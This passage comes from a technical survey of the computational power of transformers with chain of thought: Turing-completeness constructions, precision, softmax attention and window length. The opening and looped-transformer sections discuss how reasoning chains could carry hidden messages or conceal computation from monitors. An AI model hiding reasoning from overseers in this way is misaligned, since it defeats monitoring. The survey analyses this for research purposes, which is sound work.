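Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define a model's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation it can perform without passing through a step that people can interpret. If tokens count as interpretable, only the depth of one pass matters. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 sequential elementary operations at the maximum text length, and doubling the length adds only 20. If a model fed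 back a thousand uninterpretable vectors instead of tokens, the bound would be about a thousand times as high.

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with log precision can solve the bookshelf problem at every length unless the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input. He et al. extend this to any trained model whose chain is replaced with text that does not depend on it. Assuming a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, such a model's accuracy on random products from A₅ must fall to chance as inputs get longer. In their experiments, models that had been perfect at every length up to 128 fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent accuracy after the replacement, where chance is 1.7 percent.

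These results concern long inputs and do not establish how much reasoning a particular model can do in one pass. The eight-layer models could track about 110 permutations without intermediate tokens. Large models may also rely on intermediate tokens for problems much shorter than those for which the theorems require them. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, solved 62 percent of problems with four permutations when it could use its chain of thought, and at most 3 percent when filler replaced it. A single pass could in principle handle well over four permutations, so this result reflects what the model has learned and may not hold for models trained differently.

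The theorems also don't guarantee that people can understand the tokens. In the bookshelf simulation, each of the 120 orders could be given a different arbitrary word as its token, such as "umbrella" for EBACD, and the simulation would still work with the embedding and output layer changed to match. The proofs require only that later passes can recover the information. A chain could read as ordinary prose while carrying a hidden message, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can do this.

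They attribute the readability of today's chains of thought to training on human text, which gives tokens roughly the meanings that people give them. Further training for correct answers can weaken this link. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) still counts a chain that becomes garbled during training as a series of interpretable steps. This is deliberate, because it lets developers calculate the depth before training begins, but legibility then needs a separate test. The chain of thought of OpenAI's model Astra is substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors, although the company's chief scientist puts the model's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth may have contributed.

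## Simulation with a fixed number of bits per token

Most of the simulations described so far need more bits per number for longer runs, while the circuit simulation by Li, Liu and colleagues needs longer vectors. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang removed both requirements in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025). They prove that for every Turing machine there is a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision that simulates the machine on inputs of any length, provided the context window is long enough. Their proof uses the Post machine, another model of computation, whose memory works much like a sliding window.

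### A tape in a queue

Like a Turing machine, a Post machine has a finite number of states, but its memory is a queue. At each step it removes the symbol at the front, which is the only one it can read. This symbol and the current state determine the next state and what the machine appends at the rear.

The queue can hold a Turing machine's tape as a ring, in which the first cell follows the last. Removing the front symbol and appending it at the rear turns the ring by one cell. If the Turing machine moves right, the Post machine removes the symbol under the head and appends the newly written one, which brings the next cell to the front. For a left move, the Post machine has to turn the ring almost all the way round, because the left neighbour is at the rear and the ring turns in only one direction.

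It also has to recognise the left neighbour when it arrives. One way is to append every symbol one step late and keep the latest one in the machine's state. When the machine reads the symbol under the head, the left neighbour is still in its state, so the machine can mark it before appending it.

The 2019 proof's example machine, which accepts strings ending in b, illustrates a full rotation. After the machine reads the input ab, its four cells contain blank, a, b and blank, and the head is on cell 3. The machine then moves left to cell 2, replaces the b with an x and moves right. In the table, three symbols are in the queue and the fourth is in the state. The subscripts are cell numbers, which the machine does not store.

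| Step | Removes | Appends | Queue afterwards, front first | Held in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | blank₃, blank₀, a₁ | b₂ |
| 1 | blank₃ | marked b₂ | blank₀, a₁, marked b₂ | blank₃ |
| 2 | blank₀ | blank₃ | a₁, marked b₂, blank₃ | blank₀ |
| 3 | a₁ | blank₀ | marked b₂, blank₃, blank₀ | a₁ |
| 4 | marked b₂ | a₁ | blank₃, blank₀, a₁ | x₂ |

In step 1 the Post machine makes the left move by marking the b. Steps 2 and 3 only turn the ring. In step 4 the marked b reaches the front, and the Post machine applies the Turing machine's rule for it, which writes an x. The ring is back where it started, with an x in place of the b. The Turing machine then moves right, to cell 3, so the symbol it reads next is already at the front.

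On a ring of s cells, a Post machine takes one step to simulate a right move and s − 1 steps to simulate a left move. Simulating a Turing machine that runs for t steps on s cells therefore takes on the order of t · s Post machine steps.

### The context window as a queue

When a model with a full context window generates a token, the new token enters at one end and the oldest drops out at the other, as in a queue of fixed length. In the 2025 construction, each token consists of a symbol and a state of the Post machine. The oldest token in the window contains the symbol at the front of the queue, and the newest contains the current state. The transformer has to combine that symbol and that state to produce the next token.

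One layer with one attention head is enough for the simulation. The positional encoding depends only on a token's distance from the newest token and takes three values: 2 for the oldest place in the window, 1 for the newest token and 0 for everything in between. The attention score equals this number, so in a window of three tokens the scores are 2, 0 and 1. Hard attention selects the oldest token and copies its symbol. The residual connection preserves the state in the newest token's vector, and the feed-forward network looks up the Post machine's rule for that state and symbol.

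In this simulation, the gap between the best attention score and the next is always 1, so the best score is never tied. In the 2019 proof, that gap shrinks as the run gets longer. The attention layer here works with whole numbers no larger than 3. If the Post machine's state takes c bits, the vectors have c + 8 entries.

The input usually has fewer than s(n) symbols, so the window is not full at first. While no token is in the oldest place, the newest token gets the highest score. The feed-forward network can detect this from the retrieved number, and it outputs padding symbols until the window is full.

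The same construction applies to a universal Turing machine, so a single set of weights can compute any computable function if the prompt describes the right machine. Li and Wang add that even this description is unnecessary in principle, because the transformer could run Leonid Levin's universal search. This algorithm solves any search problem as fast as the best algorithm for it, up to a constant factor. They take this as evidence that a model of constant size can express a form of general reasoning. However, the constant factor grows exponentially with the length of the best program, so the remark has little bearing on practical reasoning.

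### Window length and memory

The main theorem determines exactly what such models can do with a window of a given length. Let WINDOW[s(n)] be the class of yes-or-no problems that a transformer of constant bit-size can solve with a window proportional to s(n) and any number of intermediate tokens. Let SPACE[s(n)] be the class that a Turing machine can solve with a number of tape cells proportional to s(n). Then, for every non-decreasing s(n) that is at least n,

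WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The queue simulation proves one direction. For the other, a Turing machine simulates the transformer by storing the latest s(n) tokens, computing the next one, deleting the oldest and reusing its working memory. Requiring s(n) to be at least n ensures that the input fits in the window.

With windows of polynomial length, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains P, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether a given Sokoban puzzle, in which a player pushes crates around a warehouse, has a solution.

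Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers reach only P because they may generate only polynomially many tokens. A window of polynomial length does not impose this limit. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a window of 50 tokens can have 10¹⁰⁰ different contents, and the run need not repeat itself until the same contents recur. If the window had to hold the whole chain of thought, the model could again generate only polynomially many tokens and could not go beyond P.

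The queue construction can discard old tokens because it keeps copying the tape. In the 2019 construction, each token records a single change, so the decoder needs every token to reconstruct the tape's contents. In the queue, every cell returns to the rear once per rotation, so the latest s(n) tokens contain a complete and current copy of the tape, apart from what the state holds. Older tokens contain only outdated copies, so the window has to grow with the machine's space and not with its running time.

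The difference is large for machines that run for a long time on a short tape. To count to a million in binary, the 2019 decoder would need access to more than a million outputs, while the queue construction needs a window of about 20 tokens, one for each cell. Ryan Williams proved in 2025 that every multi-tape Turing machine with running time t has an equivalent that uses on the order of √(t log t) space. For a trillion steps, that is roughly six million cells, up to a constant factor, though the equivalent machine may take vastly longer to run.

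### The 2019 argument against fixed precision

Pérez and colleagues concluded that fixed precision rules out Turing completeness, because it forces positions to share codes. The 2025 transformer has only three codes, and nearly all positions share the code 0. The two results are compatible because they concern different architectures.

In the 2019 architecture, the encoder has no mask and each position keeps the same code for the whole run, so swapping two input letters whose positions share a code never changes the output.

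In the 2025 architecture, a token's code changes as the sequence grows. It is 1 when the token is new, then 0, and finally 2 when the token is about to leave the window. Each token gets the code 2 exactly once, in the order in which the tokens entered, so the model reads its input one symbol at a time. At any one moment it cannot distinguish the tokens in the middle of the window, but swapping two of them changes the order in which it will read them. Masking is also part of the explanation, because the input is the beginning of the sequence and each new token depends only on the tokens before it.

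The code also depends on the length of the window. The 2 marks the token 999 places back in a window of a thousand tokens, and the token 999,999 places back in a window of a million. If it always marked the token 999 places back, the model would have a queue of a thousand symbols for inputs of every length, and it could do no more than a finite automaton.

### What still grows with the input

The learned weights and their precision stay the same for inputs of every length, but the window size and the distance that gets the code 2 vary with input length. Writing down that distance takes about log₂ s(n) bits, or 20 bits for a window of a million tokens. The term "constant bit-size" excludes these bits because it covers only learned parameters. The positional encoding follows an explicit formula and counts as part of the architecture.

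This way of counting seems reasonable, since any model with a sliding window needs to know how long the window is. A more serious restriction is that someone has to know the machine's space bound before the run begins. In their slides on *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang list this dependence as a weakness, along with the nonstandard form of the encoding. If a machine keeps using new cells forever, no finite window is long enough. *Position* treats models whose windows grow in this way as a family of systems, one for each window length.

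Li, Mao and Teng (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, give another construction, which needs neither positional encoding nor a space bound and uses only the movement of the window. Their model identifies the symbol that has just left the queue by checking whether each symbol occurs an even or odd number of times, without determining any symbol's position. Suppose the queue contains b, a, a, b, so both letters occur an even number of times. When the front symbol leaves, a, a, b remain and the number of b's is odd, so the missing symbol must be a b.

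To count the symbols, the transformer gives equal attention to every token in the window, which yields each symbol's share. A special marker occurs exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the number of tokens. Dividing another symbol's share by the marker's share gives that symbol's count. Each generated token also contains a bit that determines whether the oldest token stays in the window, so the window can grow when the computation needs more memory.

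However, the model has to count up to the length of the window, which takes a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of that length. Arithmetic that wraps around, so that 1 + 1 = 0, would remove this requirement, but the paper leaves open whether a transformer of this kind can determine with bounded precision whether a count is even. For now, the precision can stay fixed if a space bound is known, but it has to grow if the window is adaptive.

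### Fewer tokens with more queues

Simulation with a single queue is slow, because one left move on a machine with a million tape cells may take about a million tokens. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) reduce this number by distributing the tape over several queues of different lengths.

The construction first splits the tape at the head into two stacks, as the 2020 proof does. Each stack is stored in several levels of queues, with the top of the stack, which the machine uses most, in the shortest queues and deeper symbols in longer ones. With a million cells and three levels, the levels can hold 200, 20,000 and 2,000,000 symbols.

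To push a symbol, the machine waits until the first free place at level 1 comes round, which takes at most about 200 steps. When level 1 is full, it moves half of that level's contents to level 2. This takes on the order of 20,000 steps, but it leaves level 1 half full, so at least 100 pushes or pops must follow before the next transfer. The transfer therefore adds about 200 steps per operation on average. Transfers to level 3 take a hundred times as long but happen a hundredth as often, so they add about 200 more. Pops work the same way in reverse. An operation therefore takes hundreds of steps, or a few thousand with the constant factors, instead of a million.

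Using queues of increasing length goes back to a 1993 paper by M. Hühne, whose machines can leave one queue untouched while they work on another. A transformer of this kind cannot do that, because every new token adds one symbol to each queue and moves all the queues forward. When symbols pass from one level to another, the right places in both queues therefore have to reach the front at the same time. Li and Wang achieve this by dividing each level into halves and adding a buffer queue.

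Each stack thus needs three queues per level. A machine with k tapes has 2k stacks, so k′ levels require 6kk′ queues. Each queue needs one attention head, which reads the token at a fixed distance equal to the queue's length minus one. If K is the number of heads per layer times the number of layers, then K = 6kk′, and the theorem gives

- a window of s(n) + 1 tokens,
- on the order of s(n)^(6k/K) tokens per machine step, which is s(n)^(1/k′).

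A large enough K makes the exponent as small as desired. For two tapes and a million cells, K = 24 gives about a thousand tokens per machine step, and K = 72 gives about ten, again up to constant factors. These factors grow with the number of levels because each level adds its own transfers.

Each token attends to only K others, so the time needed to generate a token does not grow with the window. Li and Wang conclude that universal computation does not require the quadratic computation time of full attention. They note that designers of sparse attention have already tried similar patterns, in which a token attends to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back. With K = 6,000, which they consider typical of modern language models, their construction could use exactly these distances for any tape of up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells.

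The comparison with modern models is misleading in that the construction needs a far larger vocabulary than any language model has. Every token records one symbol for each queue, so with three possible symbols and K = 24, the vocabulary must contain all 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, combinations. For K = 6,000, the number of combinations has 2,863 digits. The vocabulary is constant only in the sense that it does not depend on the input. A model could presumably spread each record over several ordinary tokens, but the chain would be longer.

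Li and Wang leave open whether a constant number of tokens per machine step is possible with the same window, and how to adapt the positional encoding when the space bound is unknown in advance.

### Repeated passes in place of tokens

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, October 2026) uses a *looped transformer*, which applies the same block of layers L times before it generates a token. Each repetition carries out one step of the queue machine, so the model outputs only every L-th step.

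The intermediate results must remain available to later passes. Transformers normally keep a KV cache, which stores the keys and values that each layer has computed for earlier positions. In the looped model, each repetition has its own part of the cache, so the second repetition at a new position, for example, can read only what the second repetition wrote at earlier positions.

Zhou and Lu illustrate this with L = 3 and a queue of length 7, in which each step reads the symbol that the machine appended six steps earlier.

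| Pass | Machine steps | Reads the symbols from steps | Stored at position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 9, 10, 11 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 12, 13, 14 | 6, 7, 8 | 2 |

Every pass reads from two positions back, so a window of three positions can simulate a queue of seven symbols. This works because 7 is one more than a multiple of 3. With a queue of length 6, step 9 would need the symbol from step 4. Step 9 takes place in the first repetition, which cannot read that symbol because it is in the second repetition's part of the cache. Zhou and Lu therefore adjust every queue's length to fit the number of repetitions.

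Their theorem combines this with the levels of the previous construction. With k levels, the looped transformer needs a window on the order of s(n)/L and on the order of t(n) · s(n)^(1/k)/L tokens in total. The number of repetitions L can be at most on the order of s(n)^(1/k), so the bound on the number of tokens never falls below the order of t(n). The weights and their precision do not depend on n or L.

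The loop reduces only the number of visible tokens. The cache still holds on the order of s(n) entries, and the model applies its block as many times as it would without the loop. With one level and L close to s(n), the window shrinks to a constant number of positions, each with a large cache. Window length then no longer measures the model's memory, so the equation WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)] does not carry over to looped models.

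The construction also starts with the input already in the cache, in the right arrangement. Zhou and Lu do not count the computation needed to put it there, and they do not prove that a transformer would produce this arrangement by processing a prompt in the usual way.

Softmax can replace hard attention here. If the correct position's score is 256 higher than all the others, every other position's exponential rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit softmax, and the result is the same as with hard attention. This depends on how the software calculates softmax, and a version that keeps every weight above zero would not work.

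In Zhou and Lu's construction, the number of visible tokens need not indicate how much sequential computation the model has done, and they conjecture that the same is true of practical models. A reader of the chain sees only every L-th state, and the hidden depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to measure grows with L. Zhou and Lu also suspect that such computations would be hard to learn, because training on text supervises only the tokens that the model writes down.

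### Token counts for one machine

The table gives figures for a two-tape machine that runs for a billion steps on a million cells. It omits constant factors, except in the precision figure for the 2019 proof.

| Construction | Precision | Window | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 proof | about 150 bits | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| One queue | fixed | 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Two levels of queues | fixed | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
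| Three levels of queues | fixed | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ |
| Two levels, 1,000 repetitions per token | fixed | 10³ | 10⁹ |

At a thousand tokens per second, the single queue would take about 32,000 years, two levels of queues 32 years, and the 2019 construction 12 days. But the amount of work per token differs. The 2019 decoder compares every new query with all earlier positions, which makes about 5 · 10¹⁷ comparisons in a single layer. With two levels of queues, the model needs only 24 lookups per token, or about 2.4 · 10¹³ in total, if the software goes directly to the known distances. By this measure, two levels of queues require far less work than the 2019 construction, despite generating a thousand times as many tokens. The looped version generates only a billion tokens but applies its block about 10¹² times, so it would run no faster than the version without a loop.

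## Replacing hard attention with softmax

Most of the constructions so far rely on hard attention to read a single position. Softmax also gives some weight to the other positions, and those weights add up as the sequence grows.

If the right position scores 5 points higher than each of the others, softmax gives it e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of any one of them. With n positions, its share of the total weight is about 148/(148 + n − 1).

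| Positions | Weight of the right position at a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.3% | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 16.1 |

If the right position holds a 1 and all others hold a 0, the lookup returns 0.94 with ten positions but only 0.0015 with 100,000.

The gap in the last column grows only with the logarithm of the length n. Some theorists therefore multiply all scores by ln n, which turns a gap of 2 into 2 ln n and leaves the wrong positions with less than 1/n of the total weight. This is not enough for the 2019 construction, because its gaps shrink as a power of the number of steps. A proof for softmax needs either lookups whose gaps stay wide or a method that doesn't need exact lookups.

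### Counting instead of looking up

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, do without exact lookups. They use C-RASP, short for Counting RASP, a small language whose programs a softmax transformer can carry out. At each position of a sequence, a C-RASP program can

- check which letter stands there;
- combine such checks with "and", "or" and "not";
- count the positions so far at which a condition holds;
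- add counts and constants, and compare the sums.

Let #[...] stand for the number of positions so far at which the condition in brackets holds. The program

#[a and #[b] > 0] = 0

then checks that no a comes after a b. It is true at the end of aab and false at the end of aba, where the last a has one b before it.

Softmax handles counting well. If all scores are equal, it gives every position exactly the same weight, as hard attention does, and attention returns each symbol's count divided by the number of positions, n. After aab, the shares are 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b, and comparing them gives the same result as comparing the counts. But two shares can differ by as little as 1/n, so Jiang and colleagues allow units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Ordinary units can approximate this jump closely enough for any given length, but not for all lengths at once.

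The proof gets from counting to Turing completeness by simulating a *counter machine*, which has a finite number of states and, instead of a tape, a few counters that hold whole numbers. At each step the machine checks which counters are zero, adds a fixed amount to each counter or subtracts one, and changes its state. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can.

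Counters can store a tape's contents because two stacks can replace the tape, as in the 2020 proof, and each stack can be written as a whole number. One way is to write a 1, then the stack's symbols from bottom to top, and read the result in binary. A stack with a 1 at the bottom and a 0 on top becomes 110, which is 6. Pushing a 1 gives 1101, or 13. To get from 6 to 13, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from one counter and adds 2 to another until the first reaches 0, then adds 1 to the second.

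For each step of the counter machine, the transformer writes one token naming the transition made, so the last token determines the current state. Each transition changes a counter by a fixed amount, so the model can compute the counter's value from its starting value and the number of times each transition has occurred. The 2019 decoder similarly finds the Turing machine's head position by averaging the moves, but it then has to look up the last visit to that cell. This lookup is unnecessary for a counter machine because it has no cells.

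Jiang and colleagues illustrate this by checking whether the number of a's is even, which C-RASP cannot do without intermediate tokens. A counter starts at the number of a's. If the counter is positive, the machine subtracts 2 and the model writes "minus"; if it is zero, the model writes "accept". The run on the input aabaa is as follows.

| Tokens so far | #[a] − 2 · #[minus] | Next token |
|---|---|---|
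| none | 4 | minus |
| minus | 2 | minus |
| minus, minus | 0 | accept |

With three a's, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1. No rule applies to −1, so the run stops without accepting.

The method is extremely slow. A stack of 50 symbols corresponds to a number greater than 10¹⁵, and pushing one more symbol onto it in the scheme above takes at least that many steps and tokens.

### Inputs in which order matters

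The counters have to start with the input, and the model can easily count how often each letter occurs. A *unary* input contains only a's, so their number determines the whole input. Letter counts are also enough for *letter-bounded* languages, in which the letters come in a fixed order, such as all a's before all b's before all c's. The model can check the order with a condition like the one above, and the counts determine everything else. For both kinds of language, C-RASP with intermediate tokens is Turing complete. They include nontrivial languages, such as the set of strings of a's whose length is prime, and the set of strings of a's, then b's, then c's in which the number of c's is the product of the numbers of a's and b's.

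Jiang and colleagues prove that a softmax model without positional encodings is not Turing complete for arbitrary inputs over two letters. Information about the first k symbols reaches later tokens only through a fixed number of counts, which together carry a number of bits proportional to log k. Recognising palindromes requires far more, because the model must distinguish every possible first half when it checks the second. A 40-letter palindrome over a and b has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible first halves. Each additional letter in the first half doubles this number, while the number of cases the counts can distinguish grows only polynomially. Writing more tokens does not help, because they depend on the first half through the same counts. Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder does not need positional encodings because hard attention lets it read individual tokens.

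Jiang and colleagues solve the problem with a *relative positional encoding*, which adds a bonus to the attention score for certain pairs of positions. The binary digits of the current position select earlier positions. The digits after the first 0 correspond, in order, to positions from the start of the input, and each 1 selects its corresponding position. For example, position 9 is 1001 in binary. The digits after the first 0 are 01, so position 9 selects position 2.

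With this encoding, the model can convert the input into numbers. It writes filler tokens until the current position selects exactly the positions that contain an a, which it can check by counting, and then writes a marker. It does the same for every other letter. For the input ab, this happens at these lengths:

| Length of the sequence | In binary | Digits after the first 0 | Selected position |
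|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1, which holds the a |
| 9 | 1001 | 01 | 2, which holds the b |

The numbers 5 and 9 determine the word. The model can recover them later by counting the tokens before each marker, and the counter machine starts with these numbers in its counters. Since this works for any word, softmax transformers with this encoding are Turing complete without restrictions on the input. The encoding is the same for every machine and contains no learned parameters.

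Relative encodings in real models usually depend on the distance between two tokens, whereas this one depends on the binary digits of one position and the exact place of the other. It also requires very long sequences just to read the input. The sequence must be at least 2²¹ tokens long, or about two million, for the model to select the last letter of a 20-letter word.

### The guarantee for longer inputs

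Jiang and colleagues also prove that these solutions are *length-generalisable*, meaning that a certain idealised learner, trained on short inputs, finds a transformer that works on longer ones. The learner comes from a 2025 framework by Xinting Huang and others. For each length limit, it takes the transformers that produce the correct tokens on every input up to that limit and picks one that is nearly the simplest, judged by the number of attention heads, the precision and the size of the weights. Under the theorem, every language with a C-RASP program of this kind has a training length beyond which the learner picks a transformer that recognises the language.

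The guarantee does not specify that training length, which may be very large. It also assumes that the learner sees every input up to that length, fits all of them perfectly and can search the whole space of transformers for a simple one. Gradient descent, the method used to train real models, does none of this reliably. The guarantee still goes further than the hard-attention proofs, which show only that suitable weights exist.

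To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks: recognising primes, powers of two, divisibility, greatest common divisors and products. The models had to write out the transitions of a counter machine, and an answer counted as correct only if every token was right. Training inputs had 1 to 100 symbols. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five tasks.

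| Input and encoding | 1–100 symbols | 101–200 | 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary, no positional encoding | 99.90–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.70–100% |
| Binary, with the relative encoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, without it | 64.4–95.0% | 0.02–0.40% | 0% |

The models with the relative encoding had one layer and one attention head, while those without it had six layers and four heads, so size does not explain their advantage. The results fit the theory's prediction that binary inputs require the encoding.

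The experiments are weaker evidence for the construction itself. In the unary tasks, the target had one transition per input symbol, so the models never had to produce the very long runs that the proof relies on. For a binary input of 100 symbols, the proof's conversion into numbers would alone take more than 10³⁰ tokens, so the models for binary inputs cannot have carried it out either. The unary prime task also has only one possible input of each length, so there were only 100 different training inputs.

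### Lookups with a wide gap

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Moritz Brösamle and Stephan Eckstein keep the lookups but widen the gaps between the scores for right and wrong positions. They first construct a hard-attention transformer whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. On the sequences it has to process, the numbers in its working vectors also take only these values. The model uses the same kind of binary code for positions as *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, which keeps the dot product for a wrong position at least 2 below that for the right one. With r binary digits, the model can handle sequences of up to 2ʳ tokens.

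As in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token records one machine step. After every r of these tokens, the model writes the current head positions in binary. Later tokens start from the most recent of these records and add the moves made since then, one per layer.

The model then has to find the last visit to the current cell. All visits to that cell have the same binary code and so the same score. Adding the 2019 proof's tiny bonus for later steps would make the gaps between scores shrink again. The model instead finds the position of the last visit by binary search, one digit per layer.

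Suppose that r is 4, that the tokens at positions 5, 9 and 12 wrote to the cell, and that the model is now at position 14.

| Layer of the search | Did a token in this range write to the cell? | Answer | Digits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 15 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 12 to 15 | yes | 11 |
| 3 | 14 to 15 | no | 110 |
| 4 | 13 | no | 1100 |

The result, 1100, is binary for 12, and one more layer fetches the symbol at position 12. The search takes 20 layers for a sequence of a million tokens.

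Each attention step answers one yes-or-no question: whether any token passes a given test. The token at the start of the input is the fallback. Its dot product is at least 1 higher than that of every token that fails the test, and 1 lower than that of every token that passes. It has the value 0 and all other tokens have the value 1, so attention returns 1 if any token passes and 0 otherwise. Ties between passing tokens don't change the result, because the average of several 1s is still 1. *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* had already used this kind of search, in a model that feeds back vectors instead of tokens.

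Because the gaps are wide, converting to softmax requires only moderate scaling of the queries and keys. For sequences of 65,536 tokens and keys with 128 entries, multiplying all queries and keys by about 13.3 is enough. This multiplies the scores by about 177 and leaves the wrong positions with at most about 1 percent of the weight combined.

An additional feed-forward network after each attention step removes the remaining error by moving every number within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that value, so errors cannot build up from layer to layer. This doubles the number of layers. The correction works because each entry can take only three values. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the number of possible values grows with the sequence, so a network that rounded to them would have to grow too.

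### Rounding

The same property makes the construction robust to rounding. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has enough precision for sequences of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also tested the layer-norm hash that Merrill and Sabharwal use to identify cells, and found that rounding the hash values makes some cells match a neighbour better than they match themselves.

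| Number format | First failure they report |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 | cell 7 matches cell 6 |
| 16-bit | cell 8 matches cell 7 |
| 32-bit | cell 61 matches cell 60 |
| 64-bit | cell 7,875 matches cell 7,874 |

The hash still works with logarithmically many bits, as the theorem states, but the constant factor matters at the precision of real hardware.

In exchange, the softmax model needs many layers. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, are enough for about 8,000 machine steps. They consider this a loose bound because a more compact construction could do several operations in the same layer.

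### Periodic summaries

Without summaries, the sequence grows with every machine step, although most of the old tokens record symbols that the machine has since overwritten. In a *summarised chain of thought*, the model occasionally writes a summary of the machine's current tape contents, head positions and state. A program outside the model then deletes everything else, and the model continues from the summary. Several earlier methods work this way, and one of them, PENCIL, came with a similar proof for hard attention.

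If the model summarised after every step, it would use nearly all its tokens to copy the tape, and if it summarised too rarely, the context would become long again. In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, the model writes a new summary once the current segment is about four times as long as the summary or input it started from. The number of tokens used for copying then stays proportional to the number of steps simulated between summaries.

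For a machine that takes t steps on s cells with an input of n symbols, all segments together have at most 8t + 2n + 4 tokens, and no segment has more than 8(s + 3). A machine that runs for a million steps on 20 cells needs at most about eight million tokens, in segments of no more than 184. Without summaries, the context could reach about four million tokens. The number of layers now depends on the logarithm of the space instead of the running time.

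Li and Wang's queue also limits the context to the machine's space, but it copies the tape continuously, which takes many tokens per machine step. Summaries take only a constant number of tokens per step on average, but they require a program that resets the context.

### What each construction lets grow

The table compares the constructions for a machine that takes t steps on s cells. It omits constant factors and follows Brösamle and Eckstein's analysis.

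| Construction | Attention | Layers | Vector length | Bits per number | Tokens | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | fixed | fixed | log t | t | t |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | softmax with rounding | fixed | log t | fixed | t log t | t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | fixed | fixed | t | exponential in t | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log t | log t | log log t | t | t |
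| The same with summaries | softmax | log s | log s | log log s | t | s |

Li, Liu and colleagues need more than t parameters to keep precision fixed, because their positional encoding has to store the whole circuit. In Brösamle and Eckstein's model, the number of parameters grows only with the cube of the logarithm of t.

Kolaitis and Sengupta list the precision of Jiang and colleagues' construction as logarithmic, which is correct relative to the length of the sequence. But the sequence can be exponentially longer than the Turing machine's run, so the number of bits needed can grow linearly with the number of steps simulated.

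Jiang and colleagues' construction uses the same weights for inputs of every length. Brösamle and Eckstein know of no other Turing-completeness proof for softmax transformers that does this. Their own theorem gives a different model for each bound on time or space, and a run that exceeds the bound needs a larger model.

### Model size and precision on Sudoku

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs more precision for longer chains of thought, whereas Brösamle and Eckstein's mainly needs a larger model. Brösamle and Eckstein tested which helps in practice by training small transformers to imitate a Sudoku solver. The solver fills in the cell with the fewest options and backtracks whenever it reaches a contradiction.

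A six-layer model with 19 million parameters learned this well when it wrote a summary about every 512 tokens. Without summaries, the same model trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens did badly even on puzzles with chains well under that length. Increasing the depth to eight layers solved the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

This agrees with their construction, but the theorem shows only that a certain size is sufficient, so it does not imply that the smaller model must fail. Training the six-layer model for two and a half times as long also helped on shorter chains. Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledge that they would need longer runs with other settings to establish that six layers are too few.

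They also trained a 12-layer model with summaries, using only puzzles that the solver finishes within 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96 percent of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which take the solver between one and nine million tokens. Hard puzzles need more steps than easy ones but about the same amount of memory, so the model never had to handle a segment much longer than those it had seen in training.

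## One fixed model with a limited context window

A deployed language model has one set of weights, a fixed number format and a maximum context length, none of which grows with the input. Every simulation described so far lets at least one of them grow. Critics therefore object that the theorems do not apply to the models people use.

In *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, Akhlaghpour (2024) reviewed sixteen papers that claim, or might seem to claim, universality for transformers. By Akhlaghpour's count, five wrongly call their models Turing complete, eight have Turing-complete models that resemble transformers only superficially, and three make no such claim but could be misread as making one. The paper concludes that, as of October 2024, nobody had shown the standard transformer to be Turing complete without add-ons or changes to its essential properties.

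The first version of the essay, from April 2023, went further and argued that every transformer is a finite-state machine because its context window has a maximum length. Akhlaghpour withdrew this argument after two readers pointed out that the attention formula works for any number of tokens, so the architecture itself has no maximum. Akhlaghpour also does not object to numbers of arbitrary finite precision, since software can always switch to a longer format.

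Guanyu Cui, Zhewei Wei and Kun He say that this essay prompted their paper, *Position*, which is stricter on both points. They define a *fixed system* as a transformer, a rule for choosing the next token from its predictions, and a context manager, which stores the whole sequence and selects which tokens enter the window. All three stay the same for every input. In a *scaling family*, the model's window, precision or size depends on the length of the input or of the run. They argue that only a fixed system can be Turing complete in the usual sense.

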